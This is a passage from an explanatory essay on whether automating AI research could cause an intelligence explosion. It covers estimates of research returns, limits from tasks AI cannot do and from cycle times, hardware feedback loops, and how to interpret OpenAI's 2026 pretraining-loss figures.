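| *b* | *r* | Months for each of the first five doublings | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 0.71 times as long |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | The same |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | Twice as long |

With a *b* of 0.5, the five doublings take just under three years, and efficiency would become infinite after 41 months if nothing stopped the growth. With a *b* of 2, the same doublings take 31 years. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation is not enough for an explosion. Yudkowsky's chip engineers, whose doublings each took half as long as the last, correspond to a *b* of 0, where improvements never get harder to find.

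### Estimating *r* from past research

If research effort grows by a steady percentage for long enough, the growth rate of efficiency settles at *r* times the growth rate of effort. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that researchers therefore often estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. If effort doubles and efficiency triples every year, *r* is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

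Efficiency growth is hard to measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that efficiency roughly triples each year, based on how much less computation it takes to train a model to the same level. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. With research effort doubling every year, *r* would then be 0.9, slightly too low for an explosion.

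Part of the gap may arise because some methods work much better in large models. Davidson imagines a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and 4 times as efficient with much more computing power. A company that discovered the method and then built much larger models would credit it with a fourfold gain. In an explosion driven by software alone, computing power would hardly grow, and the gain would stay near 1.1 times. An *r* estimated from past progress would therefore be too high.

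Davidson expects this bias to be small, because companies probably compare each new model with a recent one that used only a few times less computing power. In another of his invented examples, the correction reduces a year's gain from about 3-fold to 2.5-fold. If effort doubled over that year, *r* would fall from 1.6 to 1.3.

A small bias could still matter a great deal. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates *r* for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, so lowering the central estimate by 7% would bring it below 1. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency grows differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else in the model would remove only 24%. When his simulations are ranked by efficiency growth,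 an explosion occurs in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth.

### Research tasks that AI cannot do

The simple equation treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that if this were right, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about growth economics.

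Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. People have to do the remaining tasks, which limits how much research output can grow. With the value he uses for how easily one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise output at most about six-fold, compared with two-fold in Clancy's stricter example. On 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold.

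Greater capability does not help for long without greater efficiency, since a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion in this model requires both to improve fast enough. The return for capability must also exceed 1, and Tadepalli estimates it at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of them.

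The capability figure relies on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds on half the tasks. This length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli converts it into a share of research tasks by assuming that very long tasks become rarer in a regular mathematical pattern.

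Ord (2026) cautions in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an AI that never failed at the kinds of task in METR's tests would have an infinite score, yet could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. The capability condition is therefore less certain than the central estimate of 3.45 suggests.

### Experiments, cycle times and factories

Tadepalli's simulations cover only whether AI can replace human thinking. They leave out the computing power researchers need to train models and run experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists training data and computing power for experiments as possible brakes on software progress.

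Suppose that research effort depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments. Doubling the number of researchers alone then raises *R* by only 41%. If computing power stays fixed, the example with a *b* of 0.5 no longer accelerates, and every doubling takes 12 months. More efficient software would offset part of this slowdown, because many experiments would need less computing power.

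The equation also assumes that each improvement is available immediately. In practice, developers have to build and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that, however much each generation improves on the last, progress can approach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

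Some cycles take seconds, such as those in which an AI rewrites the software tools around it. Designing a better pretraining process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Ord expects the quickest cycles to run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones advance too.

Ord finds it plausible that the generation time would reach a minimum while each generation still improved by a fixed percentage. Growth would then speed up, settle at a new steady rate, and eventually level off. This resembles one of Hanson's transitions, but Ord derives it from the length of the cycle rather than from earlier transitions. The new rate could still be very high. If each cycle took a month and doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He also warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress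 every year, with many of the same dangers.

AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, an informal essay from a research group that studies AI takeoff, gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself:

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Chance of sustained acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms | About 50% |
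| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips made | About 80% |

These estimates are judgements rather than measurements. A feedback loop in physical production is more likely to keep accelerating than one in software, but it may start more slowly because building factories takes much longer than changing a program.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several feedback loops in one model. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single field could produce explosive growth alone. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, where AI does all software research and 5% of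 the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that people still have to do don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

An explosion in software may not cause a jump in gross world product. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed economic models of very advanced AI, found that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone.

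*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends a similar model to several organisations that share improvements. In this model, their combined progress can become self-amplifying even if none of them could achieve this alone. Hanson's expectation of fast growth without a single winner is therefore consistent with strong recursive self-improvement, provided that enough of the improvements spread.

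### What OpenAI's loss record shows

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that seem to show AI progress suddenly accelerating. Companies usually first pretrain a language model, which means having it predict the next token, or small piece of text, in a vast collection of documents. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like solving problems correctly. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

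According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had one of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures are natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI measured for 13 models on its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one. The break is more striking because steady growth in computing power normally brings smaller and smaller reductions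 in loss.

These figures can't show that AI caused the break. gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once, and quickly built larger models with computing power it had not been able to use well before. gw thinks anyone who credits AI should first rule this out.

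The earlier figures support gw's account of uneven progress. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is more than three and a half years of progress at the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to the period before the break. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The flat line before 2026 therefore averages a large drop and a long plateau. Catching up after such a plateau would look like a sharp break, though AI may have helped with the catching up.

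The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI used only a small amount of unseen text, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, in 2024, so it might distort the earlier trend but would not explain a break in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Ord worried that the graph's shape was an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this and thinks the figures make it more likely that progress is accelerating.

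Loss also doesn't capture a large part of what makes a model useful. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with the later o3. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, mostly because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the same limitation when he published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

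There is now a mismatch in the opposite direction too. OpenAI's loss shows a break, but two broad measures of capability, ECI and MCI, do not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). On 5 December, METR tentatively suggested that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens.

A break in a capability score can be just as hard to interpret. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at ECI company by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. People credited Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help write code, but nobody had proposed this explanation for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The blogger suspects that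 both companies gained from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. If a feedback loop had caused the speed-ups, one would expect each company to keep accelerating, but each seems to have sped up only once.

To estimate *r*, researchers would need to know how much OpenAI's software improved at constant computing power and how much research effort this took. A graph of loss against release date shows neither, because it combines better algorithms and data with larger training runs. The loss figures are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but weak evidence about why. Pachocki also wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The loss figures up to November 2026 do not test this forecast of what a feedback loop might do.

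### Human researchers as the precedent

The research equation partly meets both Yudkowsky's demand for a model of how research works and Hanson's demand for tested theories, and it doesn't use the growth rates of foraging, farming or industrial economies.

But most of the data behind *b* and *c* come from years in which people did nearly all the research. To apply them to an explosion, forecasters have to assume that AI researchers would waste about as much effort as people do and that ideas would get harder to find at about the same rate. A million copies of one model might all try the same approach, which would lower *c*. They might also share results instantly and divide the work better than people can, which would raise it. If *c* fell by a tenth, Tadepalli's central estimate of *r* would fall from 1.07 to 0.96, and if *c* rose by a tenth, it would rise to 1.18. A modest difference between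 human and AI researchers could therefore determine whether progress accelerates or slows.

Dividing one growth rate by another also works only if both have been fairly steady, and neither would be steady in an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research outside these conditions as future work.

This work also still largely leaves out AI that is more intelligent than people. Ord calls the efficiency model a "labour explosion" because it assumes that AI does research at a human level and only becomes cheaper to run. He treats this as something of a lower limit, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, but he says nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli's capability measure covers part of this gap by letting AI take on tasks it could not do before. It does not measure how much better than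 people AI might do those tasks, which was central to Yudkowsky's case.

This is a smaller version of the problem that Yudkowsky used the Lucas critique to raise. Hanson extrapolated from farming and industry to AI, while the newer models extrapolate from people improving AI software to AI improving it, often only a few years later. Because the task stays much the same and only the researcher changes, their estimates deserve more trust than Hanson's doubling time. Researchers can also revise these estimates as AI takes over more of the work.

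Even good measurements might not show whether an explosion is in progress. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the simple equation would suggest that it was going to reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that if this pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating but the measure would stay finite at every date. Whether it reaches infinity depends on returns at levels that nobody has reached yet. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, and Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed to measure efficiency gains at constant computing power.
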